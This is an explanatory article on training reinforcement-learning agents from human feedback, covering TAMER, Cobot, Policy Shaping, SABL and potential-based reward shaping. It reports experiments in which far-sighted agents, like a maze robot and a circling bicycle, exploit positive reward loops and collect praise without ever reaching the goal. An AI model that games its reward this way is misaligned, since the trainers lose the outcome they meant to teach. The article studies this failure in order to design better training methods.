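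The program could not interpret a reward as a hint. It applied every reward to the current situation, so a trainer who rewarded the bowl to point it out was in effect praising the robot for whatever it had just done. Changing how far ahead the program looked would not have solved this. Many people stopped rewarding objects when they noticed that it made no difference. Designers could give trainers a separate way to make suggestions, so that they wouldn't have to use rewards for this.

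Another question is how long people keep giving feedback. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes, Cobot did something unprompted, such as introducing two users or bringing up a topic from the *Boston Globe*. Users could reward or punish it, and it also counted a hug as mild praise and a spank as mild criticism. Over five months in 2000, it took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. A handful of dedicated users did much of the training.

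Cobot learned what its more enthusiastic trainers liked, but its average reward went down. Some users grew bored with it, and satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, was a poor guide to how well Cobot was doing.

Feedback doesn't always taper off. Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to, but their participants gave more and more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training. The participants said they had realised that their feedback was working, even though the robot didn't respond at once. This result is easy to reconcile with the Cobot study. Sophie's trainers earned more money if the robot baked the cake, and they could stop when they were satisfied. Cobot's users were volunteers with other things to do, and Cobot kept asking for their attention for months.

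### What silence does to the learner

An agent that tries to collect reward may drop a behaviour when a satisfied trainer stops giving feedback on it. In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues compare this with a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to collect praise, she has no reason to share once he leaves the room. But she may instead take his praise as a sign that sharing is worthwhile, and his absence is no evidence against that.

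A child who reads praise and blame this way can also learn more from each instance. Ho and colleagues describe a toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing onto a chair from which he could reach a shiny knife on the counter. If he asks why she objected, he may work out that the knife is off limits too, though she has never scolded him for touching it. A reward maximiser learns only that climbing the chair brings a scolding, unless its designer has given it some other way to generalise.

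Children often keep doing what they were rewarded for after the rewards stop. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues review, researchers gave children stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, these children were still eating more of it than children who had only been offered it. They may have taken on the adults' view of vegetables, but a simpler explanation is that they got used to the taste by eating more of it.

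Evidence from adults is more direct. In studies that Ho and colleagues cite, people took praise as a good sign when they thought the teacher didn't know how able they were. When they thought the teacher did know, they took praise badly and criticism well, perhaps because teachers rarely praise a capable student for an easy answer. Praise therefore works differently from a food reward, because it can become unpleasant when the learner thinks about why it was given.

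### How far the findings carry

The garden path has nine tiles, and its trainers were online workers who knew that the dog was a cartoon and had little to lose. The dogs also had no wishes of their own, whereas a real dog may like digging in flowerbeds, and its owner then has to offer it something it likes more. Ho and colleagues leave open whether parents create similar loops for their children, and whether children exploit them. They did not tell any trainers that the learner was a robot or an AI system, although the experiments with Sophie and with Knox and Stone's maze suggest that people treat such learners in much the same way.

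The trainers' intentions are harder to know. A positive loop shows that a person's feedback would not work as a set of incentives, but the person may still have meant it as one. Loops are easy to overlook, and Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create them by mistake. The experiments with live learners partly address this, because trainers kept rewarding the circling dogs. But each trainer saw at most 100 steps and wasn't told how the dog learned. Researchers could settle the matter by telling half of the trainers that the dog would do anything for another treat. If those trainers still created loops, the problem would be partly their skill at designing incentives, and not only their expectations about how the dog behaves.

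The trainers may also have been thinking of a dog that loves treats but doesn't plan ahead, which would be a sensible view of dogs. Feedback designed for such a dog could look exactly like feedback designed for a verdict reader. Ho and colleagues point out that most trainers thought a dog would accept two scoldings for the sake of four praises. But a dog could like the whole sequence without walking into a flowerbed to start it. The garden path can't show which kind of learner the trainers had in mind, because a reward maximiser with γ = 0 and a verdict reader choose the same steps.

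## How does an agent learn from feedback without looking ahead?

People keep rewarding correct steps however the learner uses the rewards, so a designer can build an agent that suits this habit. Knox and Stone's TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) treats each key press as a judgement of something the agent has just done. It divides the feedback from each press among the recent actions the trainer may have meant, fits a reward model to the results, and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Other programs treat the press as evidence about which action is right and, like TAMER, don't choose actions to get more presses later.

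### The trainer looks ahead

TAMER relies on a trainer who has already thought about the long-term effects of each action. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of checkers, where a trainer can press "bad" straight after a move that loses no pieces but will cause trouble later.

They call it a conjecture that people judge actions this way, and whether it holds depends on the trainer. Someone who pressed "good" for every captured piece would train a reckless checkers player, and nothing in TAMER would correct the mistake.

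When Knox and colleagues tried a reward model that rated states but not actions, the agent learned almost nothing. That model requires the trainer to rank all the states correctly, whereas a model that rates actions only has to rate the best action highest in each state. The model that rates actions therefore doesn't need to predict the exact strength of the trainer's feedback, as long as it ranks the actions correctly.

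TAMER always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback and has no special procedure for trying new things. If the trainer dislikes that action, pressing "bad" a few times lowers its prediction below that of another action. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about a good action. TAMER also doesn't update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left satisfied.

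In code, TAMER is a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. Knox and Stone published instructions for converting Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm, into TAMER. The programmer sets γ to 0, replaces the task's reward with the trainer's key presses, makes the agent always take the top-rated action, skips the update when there is no feedback, and switches off the mechanism that passes credit back to earlier steps. Knox and Stone also suggest making each update smaller.

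### One press on the mountain car

The mountain car is a standard test problem in which a car sits in a valley between two hills. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up the right-hand hill to the goal, so it has to rock back and forth to gather speed. At each step it can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. A good trainer will praise it for driving away from the goal when that builds up speed.

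In Knox and Stone's version a step lasted about 150 milliseconds, too short for anyone to judge before the next one began. They assumed that each press refers to a single step, and gave every recent step a share of credit equal to the probability that the trainer meant it:

c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over the time during which the step lasted

f is the probability density of the trainer's delay. For the mountain car, every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was assumed to be equally likely, so the density in that window is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 per second. A 0.15-second step that lies wholly inside the window gets 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 of the credit.

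Suppose the car rolls left up the slope, then starts rolling back to the right while still accelerating left, which slows it down. The trainer presses "bad" just as a step ends.

| Time before the press | What the car was doing | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.45 s | Rolling left, accelerating left (correct) | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.30 s | Rolling right, accelerating left (wrong) | 0.375 |
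| 0.30 to 0.15 s | Rolling right, accelerating left (wrong) | 0.25 |
| 0.15 to 0 s | Rolling right, accelerating left (wrong) | 0 |

The last step gets none of the blame because it is too recent for the trainer to have reacted to it. The step before it gets 0.25 because only its first 0.1 seconds fall inside the window. In total, the correct action gets 0.375 of the blame and the wrong one gets 0.625.

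A simplified reward model might hold one number for each combination of movement and action. (The real one used overlapping features of the car's position and speed.) Say it currently predicts 0.20 for accelerating left while rolling left, 0.05 for accelerating left while rolling right, and 0.01 for accelerating right while rolling right. The prediction for the press is the credit-weighted sum, 0.375 × 0.20 + 0.625 × 0.05 = 0.106. The actual press is −1, so the error is −1.106. Each number then changes by the step size times the error times its share of credit. With a step size of 0.1, which is larger than TAMER agents normally use but easier to follow, the update is:

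- Accelerating left while rolling left: 0.20 − 0.1 × 1.106 × 0.375 = 0.159
- Accelerating left while rolling right: 0.05 − 0.1 × 1.106 × 0.625 = −0.019

When the car is rolling right, the prediction for accelerating right is now the higher of the two, so the agent switches to that action. The correct action has also lost some of its value, because the program couldn't tell exactly which step the trainer meant, but later praise can restore it.

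A flat window only roughly matches human reaction times. Knox and colleagues instead proposed a gamma distribution, which rises quickly to a peak and then tails off. It resembles the delays that the psychologist William Hockley measured when people searched a display and pressed a key. Whatever the distribution's shape, the shares of one feedback signal add up to 1. They all go to past steps, so dividing up a delayed signal doesn't require the agent to plan.

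### Tetris, the mountain car and bowling

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER on Tetris, where each action was the final placement of a falling piece. The pieces fell slowly enough for trainers to judge each placement separately. The reward model compared the board before and after a placement, so the agent considered the immediate result of its move but not any feedback it might get for later moves.

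Nine people trained agents, with two practice runs before the real session. Practice took about ten minutes and the real session about fifteen. By the third game, the agents cleared almost 66 lines on average. The table compares these agents with programs that learned from the game alone.

| Method | Lines in game 3 | Best average | Games needed for best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
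| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned fastest by a wide margin, but the best of the other programs eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

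The mountain car results were closer. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 attempts at the hill. Knox and Stone compared the second and third agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), one tuned to do well over three attempts and the other over 20. TAMER beat the three-attempt version throughout. It beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts, and then the two did about equally well. The five best trainers produced agents that beat both versions, while the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the rest.

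Knox and Stone told the mountain car trainers not to reward an action they expected but hadn't yet seen, which helped them give the kind of feedback that TAMER assumes. Without this instruction, some would probably have used rewards as hints, as most of the people who taught Sophie to bake a cake did.

Eight years later, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple reward model with a deep neural network so that the agent could learn from images. The researchers chose the Atari game *Bowling*, in which the player positions a bowler, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. Two successive screens contain 51,200 numbers. Before any human training, the researchers used screens from random play to teach part of the network to compress these to 100. The trainer's feedback then only had to adjust a small network that took those 100 numbers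 as input.

The program weighted its errors by the probability that the trainer's feedback referred to each action, this time allowing for delays of up to four seconds. A 15-minute session produced about 1,000 key presses, far fewer than the number of updates a computer can make in that time, so the program also stored all the feedback and learned from it repeatedly.

Each of the nine trainers played two games of *Bowling*, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for fifteen minutes. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes of training and outscored a professional game tester by the end. Six of the nine agents finished with a higher score than their own trainer, possibly because people find it easier to recognise a good throw than to make one.

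Five other people trained the original TAMER on the same images without success, probably because its linear model was too simple. Two leading deep reinforcement-learning programs of the time, Double DQN and A3C, also failed in 15 minutes, and in earlier work they had not mastered the game even after 50 to 100 million steps. Warnell and colleagues suggest that this was because the score changes so rarely. A trainer can comment on the bowler's position before the ball hits anything, and TAMER was designed to use this advantage. The 15-minute figure slightly understates the time needed, though, because it excludes the time spent preparing the network.

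### Feedback as evidence

TAMER's reward model predicts the amount of feedback. Policy Shaping instead treats button presses as labels, using an algorithm that Griffith and colleagues named Advise.

Suppose the trainer's accuracy, C, is 0.7 and an action has received three "right" labels and one "wrong" one. The difference, Δ, is 2, so the formula C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ) gives a probability of 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, that the action is correct. The agent also learns from the game's score, and it multiplies the probabilities from the two sources. Suppose the labelled action is going right, and learning from the score gives probabilities of 0.6 for going left and 0.4 for going right. Going left has no labels, so the formula gives it 0.5. The products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for left and 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.34 for right, so the agent will go right slightly more than half the time.

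This agent plans ahead only for the game's score, which Griffith and colleagues discounted at γ = 0.99. The trainer's labels aren't part of the return, so the agent can't increase its return by collecting them.

With a simulated teacher that commented on every move and was always right, Advise did better than a program that added feedback to the game's reward. On a scale where 0 is an agent without feedback and 1 is the best possible score, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the other program scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher commented on half the moves and was right 80 per cent of the time, Advise scored lower than the other program in Pac-Man, with 0.13 against 0.17.

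The program that added feedback to the reward sometimes got stuck in a loop when comments were rare or inaccurate. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost drove it away. In Frogger, nothing broke the loop, so Griffith and colleagues had to keep the reward for a "right" comment very small.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues repeated the test with 26 people, who watched recordings of Pac-Man and pressed keys to mark actions as correct or bad. On two boards, agents with this feedback averaged 462 and 413 points over 1,000 games, compared with 444 and 372 with a simulated teacher and 426 and 354 with no teacher. The simulated teacher marked all but one way of winning as wrong, while people could approve of several.

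Cederborg and colleagues also explain why it is hard to give feedback to an agent that adds it up. If Pac-Man walks into a trap and then escapes by a series of clever moves, the trainer must make the punishment for the mistake larger than all the praise for the escape. Otherwise the agent gains by walking into traps and escaping. A trainer who only has to label actions can call the first move wrong and the others right.

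### When the trainer says nothing

The teachers in Cederborg and colleagues' study were silent after about 30 per cent of actions. Silence carries information when people withhold praise and criticism at different rates, as many do. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, classified 227 people by how they gave feedback. They found 125 who usually rewarded correct actions but stayed silent after mistakes, 93 who usually responded to both, six who usually responded only to mistakes, and three who seldom responded at all.

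Their algorithm SABL, for Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning, describes a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ⁻. The probability of silence is then:

- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action is correct
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if the action is wrong

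A trainer might misjudge one action in ten, and stay silent after 10 per cent of the actions they think are correct and 90 per cent of those they think are wrong. The probability of silence would then be 0.18 after a correct action and 0.82 after a wrong one. If the agent had four actions to choose from, each equally likely to be correct, one silence would lower the probability that it chose correctly from 25 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the trainer were silent equally often after correct and wrong actions, the probability would stay at 25 per cent.

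SABL needs these numbers in advance, but a second version, I-SABL, estimates the trainer's habits from situations where explicit feedback has already made the right action fairly clear. If the trainer usually praised that action and gave no feedback on the others, I-SABL can treat silence elsewhere as a sign of a mistake.

Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats from a field. A rat appeared at one of 12 places, and the dog had to run towards it. SABL learned the correct response to all 12 in 53 per cent of sessions. A program that averaged feedback and ignored silence, much like TAMER, did so in 17 per cent, and one that counted silence as a reward of zero, much like Cobot, in 19 per cent. In a second study, with dog trainers only, I-SABL succeeded in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent. Loftin and colleagues think SABL learned more slowly in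 this study because dog trainers more often responded only to correct actions, whereas SABL assumed a balanced trainer.

Many volunteers dropped out before they finished training even one dog. Each rat was a separate problem, so planning would not have helped the programs. The differences between the programs come entirely from how they interpreted the trainer's presses and silences.

### How far ahead early systems looked

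Several early systems treated human feedback as reward to collect over time, but they didn't look far ahead. When a programmer writes the reward, the discount factor γ is seldom below 0.9. Knox and Stone collected the values of γ from six systems that learned from a person's rewards. Cobot used 0.7, the cake-baking robot Sophie and one other system used 0.75, two used 0.9, and one, which controlled a prosthetic arm, used 0.99.

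At γ = 0.7, a reward ten steps away keeps about 3 per cent of its value, and at 0.75 about 6 per cent. The dog on the two tiles began to pace only when γ passed about 0.82, so it would have gone through the door with Cobot's or Sophie's value and paced with 0.9. The threshold differs from task to task, but a low γ makes it harder for later praise to outweigh an immediate scolding.

The simulated robot arm in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* seems to be an exception. Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues recorded muscle signals from an able-bodied volunteer who switched between reaching, relaxing and pulling back an arm every ten seconds. The robot arm had to learn to follow these signals. The trainer saw the robot arm's position alongside the target position and pressed keys to give feedback of +0.5 or −0.5. After less than ten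 minutes of a person's time, the robot arm was on target for most of the test.

This project's steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward lost half its value in about a third of a second. If the simulation ran at normal speed and the trainer took between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds to react, the action that earned a press received between 67 and 30 per cent of its full value. Anything that happened at the next change of position, up to ten seconds later, counted for almost nothing. Looking ahead over such a short time does little more than allow for the trainer's reaction time, which TAMER handles with its delay weights.

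### What the trainer has to supply

A myopic agent needs a trainer who can tell a good action from a bad one soon after it happens. Knox and Stone had the mountain car trainers drive the car until they had a clear idea of the fastest route. In *Bowling*, trainers pressed a key about once a second. Knox and Stone left open how TAMER should work when the trainer sometimes can't see the agent or when an action's results take a long time to appear. A trainer whose standards rise can also make TAMER unlearn good behaviour, because the reward model rates a correct action lower once the trainer stops praising it.

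Even a perfectly trained myopic agent doesn't learn the goal of its actions. If someone moved the mountain car's goal to the left-hand hill, the car would still climb the right-hand one. Policy Shaping avoids part of this problem because its agent also learns from the game's score, but someone has to program that score. Knox and Stone later tested whether an agent that plans over human feedback can learn the goal from the feedback alone.

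## Why can planning for human reward keep an agent from its goal?

When Knox and Stone first let agents plan for future reward from a trainer's key presses in episodic tasks, the agents that looked furthest ahead were the worst at reaching the goal. Knox and Stone attributed the failures to positive circuits like the dog's pacing.

### What pacing is worth

From the near tile, the dog can finish for +1, or it can step back for −0.5 and forward again for +1, which returns it to the same choice. Call the return from pacing forever L. The first step contributes −0.5, the second contributes γ × 1, and everything after that is L again, two steps later:

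L = −0.5 + γ + γ²L

Solving for L gives:

L = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

L is greater than 1, the value of finishing, when γ² + γ > 1.5, which gives the threshold of about 0.82.

One solution is to offer a prize at the door worth more than L, but L grows quickly as γ approaches 1.

| γ | Return from pacing forever |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 |
| 0.999 | About 250 |
| 1 | No limit |

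Going round once before finishing delays the prize by two steps, which reduces the value of a prize of G by (1 − γ²)G. The round itself earns γ − 0.5. At γ = 0.99, a prize of 10 loses about 0.2 and the round earns 0.49, so the dog gains by going round once more. When it gets back to the near tile, it faces the same choice, so it goes round again and never goes in. At γ = 1, the delay doesn't reduce the prize's value, so no prize is large enough to make the dog go in.

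Trainers also face practical obstacles. In Knox and Stone's experiments, each press counted as +1 or −1, and a trainer could only strengthen a reward by pressing more often. To outweigh a loop worth 24.6, a trainer would have to press about 25 times for a single step, which lasted 0.8 seconds in their maze. The trainer also can't reward the agent for reaching the goal until it gets there, and an agent that finds a good loop early may never do so.

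Punishing the step back more harshly prevents pacing better than offering a bigger prize. If the punishment is p instead of 0.5, pacing gives a higher return when γ² + γ > 1 + p. The threshold for γ is about 0.62 with no punishment and about 0.97 with p = 0.9. With p = 1, pacing never gives a higher return, so to rule it out for every γ, the trainer has to punish a step back as strongly as they praise a step forward.

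This is easy with two tiles, but a maze has many loops, and the trainer has to keep the total reward around every one of them from being positive. When the robot in Knox and Stone's maze walked into a wall, it stayed where it was, so each bump was a one-step loop. If the trainer pressed a key late and rewarded a bump by accident, a far-sighted robot could earn more by bumping the wall repeatedly than by going to the goal.

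### The bicycle that went in circles

Programmers had encountered positive circuits years earlier, with rewards they had written themselves. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to teach a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because the program earned reward for the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no punishment for the rest.

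Programmers call this kind of extra reward *reward shaping*, a term borrowed from animal training that here means adding rewards to a task that already has its own. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to do this without changing which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on their paper, shows how added rewards can change the best policy, using the example of a bicycle that moves along a row of four places. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move from the last place to the goal, which gives 100. To help the program learn which way to go, the programmer adds 3 to the reward for every forward move except the one into the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 on every round trip. Without discounting, it therefore collects more reward by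 going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

The solution is to give each state a *potential*, Φ, like height on a hill, and to reward the program for the change in potential. Klassen gives the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns 3 − 1 = 2, but a move back now earns −3 − 1 = −4. A round trip therefore totals −2, as it did before the programmer added anything.

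With discounting, the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this rules out profitable loops, add up the extra reward over a journey of N steps from s₀ to s_N, discounting each step as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, the total extra reward is −Φ(s₀) whichever path the agent took. An agent that loops forever also gets −Φ(s₀), because when γ is below 1 the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero. Every policy gets the same extra reward, so the policy that was best before is still best.

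The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, which is easy to miss. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, describes a task with two exits, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing. If the programmer assigns a potential of 10 to the good exit and 1,000 to the worthless one, any agent with γ above about 0.1 will choose the worthless one. Grześ also points out that a state where the program runs out of time counts as an ending.

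Suppose a human trainer gave feedback like this, with a potential of 0 at the door, −1 at the near tile and −2 at the far tile. At γ = 0.99, going through the door earns 1, stepping back from the near tile earns −0.98, and stepping forward again earns 1.01. From the near tile, the discounted rewards for pacing forever add up to exactly 1, the same as for going through the door. The dog no longer has a reason to avoid the door, but it has no reason to go through it either. The task's own reward has to break the tie, as the reward of 100 at the goal does for the bicycle.

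A trainer who is the agent's only source of reward would have to give balanced feedback along the way and extra reward for reaching the goal. Most people don't balance their feedback, as the garden-path experiments showed.

A computer program can easily keep rewards and penalties in balance. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on tasks that involve looking through a series of images and remembering their contents. A checking program tracked how many parts of the task the agent had backed up with valid evidence. It based the reward only on changes in that number, so an agent that lost a piece of evidence and found it again gained nothing overall.

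For comparison, Chen and colleagues also trained agents that received the whole total at every step, which rewarded them repeatedly for the same piece of evidence. The agents rewarded for changes in the total completed 3.2 percentage points more of the 500 test tasks. The gain is modest, perhaps because every task had a fixed limit on actions, which restricts how much reward an agent can collect by stalling.

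### The same feedback at different discount factors

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone looked for positive circuits in feedback from real people. They began with the feedback of the 19 people who had trained the mountain car with TAMER. They fitted a reward model to each person's key presses, froze it, and used it as the reward for a new agent that could look further ahead. They repeated this for 15 values of γ between 0 and 1.

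Each agent made 4,000 attempts to drive a car up the hill, and an attempt ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top. The researchers judged the agents on their last 500 attempts. At γ = 1, the agents got the worst possible score for all 19 reward models, using all 400 steps every time. At γ = 0.99, they got that score for 18 of the 19. The agents drove best at low values of γ.

The failing agents were very good at collecting reward. For all 19 models, the agent earned more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. For 16 of them, every value of γ that led to total failure earned more reward than any value that led to a better result. The other three broke this pattern only by small margins. Knox and Stone watched the agents for five of the models at γ = 1, and each agent kept going around roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

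At γ = 1, the agents drove well at first, but their performance later collapsed, sooner for some models than for others, and did not recover. An agent presumably needs some experience to discover that repeating a loop earns reward, so a designer who tested it only briefly could conclude that planning works.

Because the reward models were frozen, the differences between values of γ can't come from differences in feedback. But the trainers had given that feedback to a myopic car, which never tried to collect more praise, so they had no reason to hold any back. Someone training a far-sighted car might notice the circling and respond. The experiment also can't show exactly which value of γ starts to keep the car from its goal, because another learning algorithm might have found more reward at the values between 0 and 1.

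### Training a planner live

In the second experiment, Knox and Stone had online workers train the planning agent directly. The workers taught a simulated robot, the "Kermitbot", to find water in a maze of 30 tiles as fast as possible. The shortest route took 19 steps. The workers knew that pressing a key faster made the feedback stronger, but they didn't know what number each key stood for.

The robot ran a program called VI-TAMER, where VI stands for *value iteration*, a standard planning method. Like TAMER, it fitted a reward model, R̂, to the trainer's key presses. Unlike TAMER, it also had a map of the maze, and it used the map to keep recalculating the value of every tile:

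V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions a, of R̂(s, a) + γV(s′)

Here s′ is the tile that action a leads to. The program went through all 30 tiles about 40 times per step, so it needed at most a few steps to find a nearly perfect plan for whatever feedback the trainer had given so far. If the robot failed to reach the water, bad planning was therefore unlikely to be the reason.

The researchers randomly assigned each trainer to one of five discount factors. They excluded people who made errors or gave almost no feedback, which left 42 trainers. A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. The table gives the number of robots that reached the water all five times, inferred from the p-values Knox and Stone reported.

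| γ | Trainers | Robots that reached the water five times | Difference from γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | p = 0.4444 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | p = 0.0325 |
| 0.99 | 7 | A smaller share than at 0.9 | No test reported |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | p = 0.0006 |

The single failure at γ = 0.7 could easily be chance, but the drop at 0.9 probably isn't, and the drop at 1 almost certainly isn't.

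At each discount factor, trainers whose robots never found the water gave more reward relative to punishment than trainers whose robots did. One would expect this if generous trainers had created loops that the robot could exploit for reward, but it would make little sense if reward measured how well the robot was doing.

After the sessions, Knox and Stone searched each reward model for positive circuits, which are loops that start and end on the same tile and have a total reward above zero. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3 per cent. The figure of 86.6 per cent given in a preview of the results in their later paper doesn't match this count. Of the seven models without a positive circuit, one came from a trainer at γ = 0.7 and two each from trainers at 0.9, 0.99 and 1.

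All ten trainers at γ = 0 had therefore created positive circuits, but each of their robots still went to the water five times. The circuits did no harm because these robots were myopic. At γ = 1, five of the seven models contained a positive circuit, and a perfect planner with such a model would never go to the water.

The trainers' own presses may not have created every one of these loops. The reward model generalised slightly from each tile to its neighbours and included a constant term, so praise in one place could raise the predicted reward for moves the trainer had never seen. The robot plans with the model, so the source of a loop makes no difference to its behaviour. But 35 of 42 is the number of faulty reward models, which only roughly indicates how many trainers gave feedback that rewarded moving in circles.

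Each group had only seven to ten people, so the exact success rates don't mean much either. Both tasks were small and used the same two keys. Knox and Stone acknowledge that a different interface, key values or instructions could change the results. However, trainers in Ho and colleagues' study also created loops when they used a slider instead of two keys.

### When trainers notice

The trainers in the maze task could see something was wrong, and many changed how they used the keys. At γ = 0, all ten trainers gave more reward than punishment. At 0.7, five of the eight did, two gave more punishment, and one gave equal amounts. At 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than reward. One trainer in the 0.9 group said afterwards that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

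Knox and Stone offer two explanations for this pattern. With a high γ, generous trainers may be excluded because their robots fail, and trainers may also become harsher. The first explanation can only account for a pattern among successful trainers. But the share of reward also fell with γ among all 42 trainers (a correlation of −0.54), and they had been assigned at random, so the robot's behaviour must have affected how people trained it. It's less clear that they became harsher as a strategy, because a robot that walks in circles makes more mistakes, and people may simply have been punishing those mistakes.

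Becoming harsher helped some trainers. As γ rose, those who succeeded gave smaller and smaller shares of reward. But about half of the people who gave more punishment than reward still left a positive circuit somewhere in the maze. The seven who left none all gave less than 0.63 units of reward for each unit of punishment. Even that ratio doesn't guarantee success, because a trainer can give mostly punishment overall and still leave one loop where the robot gets more reward than punishment each time around.

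They also had little time to work this out, since 300 steps at 0.8 seconds each take four minutes. More of them might have succeeded with an hour, or with a hint about what the robot was doing. But the maze was small enough for a trainer to see all of it at once, and loops would be harder to find in a larger task.

### Why not give only punishment?

If every reward is negative, no loop can earn a positive total reward, and the agent's best plan is to finish as quickly as possible. A designer could make every reward negative without telling the trainer, by having the "good" key send a small negative number and the "bad" key a large one. Knox and Stone considered all-negative feedback and rejected it.

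The main objection to making all feedback negative is that it gives the agent a reason to reach any ending, not just the right one. Suppose a dog being trained to go to a door receives −1 for every step. The door is ten steps away, and a pond that also ends the session is three steps away. Without discounting (γ = 1), walking to the door earns −10 and jumping into the pond earns −3, so the pond is the better choice. In Tetris, the only way to end the game is to lose, so an agent that receives only punishment should lose as soon as it can. All-negative feedback is safe only if the designer knows in advance that every ending is a good one, but then the trainer no longer decides what the goal is.

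Knox and Stone later added a pit to their maze, closer to the start than the water. They expected that an agent given only negative feedback would probably fall into the pit repeatedly. They intended the pit to represent a large class of real tasks, such as driving somewhere without crashing, in which failing is quicker than succeeding. When falling into the pit ended the attempt, few trainers managed to teach the planner at γ = 0.99 to reach the water reliably.

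Constant punishment is also an odd way to teach. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in two earlier experiments, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. To punish every step, a trainer has to go against this habit and still punish the right steps less than the wrong ones.

Eggers and colleagues modified TAMER to try to correct for overly generous trainers. Their version keeps a rating of the trainer based on how often they praise bad moves. If the rating falls too low, the program starts turning praise into punishment at random, and does so more often if the problem continues. In Wumpus World, a small grid game, with two thirds of the feedback positive, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18 in an attempt. The modified version did better but didn't get above zero within ten attempts.

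The test was brief, and the method needs a programmed reward for every action to identify undeserved praise. A designer who has such a reward could train the agent on it directly. The method also addresses a different fault from the one that planning causes. TAMER doesn't plan, so it gets stuck only when the trainer praises wrong moves, whereas a planner can get stuck in a loop even when the trainer has judged every step correctly.

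The remaining option is to change what happens after the agent reaches the goal. An animal is free to do something else once it has finished a job, so it would be strange to assume that all its reward stops there. Knox and Stone suggest that the agent could keep receiving a fixed positive reward after it reaches the goal. If the dog got 0.5 for every step it spent indoors, going through the door would be worth about 50 at γ = 0.99, twice as much as pacing. They did not test this directly and instead studied the continuing version of the task.

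## When does planning over human feedback work, and what does it gain?

Planning over human feedback works far better when the agent can keep earning reward after it reaches the goal. When Knox and Stone changed their maze task to allow this, far-sighted robots became about as easy to train as myopic ones, and some could find a way around a new obstacle. These results required a program that could plan over the whole maze, and one that planned mainly around the robot's current position did much worse.

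### Why reaching the goal stops costing the agent

In a continuing task, an agent that reaches the goal returns to the start and can earn the same praise again. Reaching the goal is therefore worth an extra γV(start), the discounted value of starting again. This bonus grows as the trainer gives more praise, so nobody has to guess how large a reward at the goal would be enough.

Suppose a generous trainer adds the same amount, c, to every reward. In a continuing task with γ below 1, the return becomes:

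(R₀ + c) + γ(R₁ + c) + γ²(R₂ + c) + … = (R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …) + c / (1 − γ)

The extra c / (1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so the policy that was best before is still best. In an episodic task that ends after N steps, the extra is:

c + γc + … + γᴺ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ)

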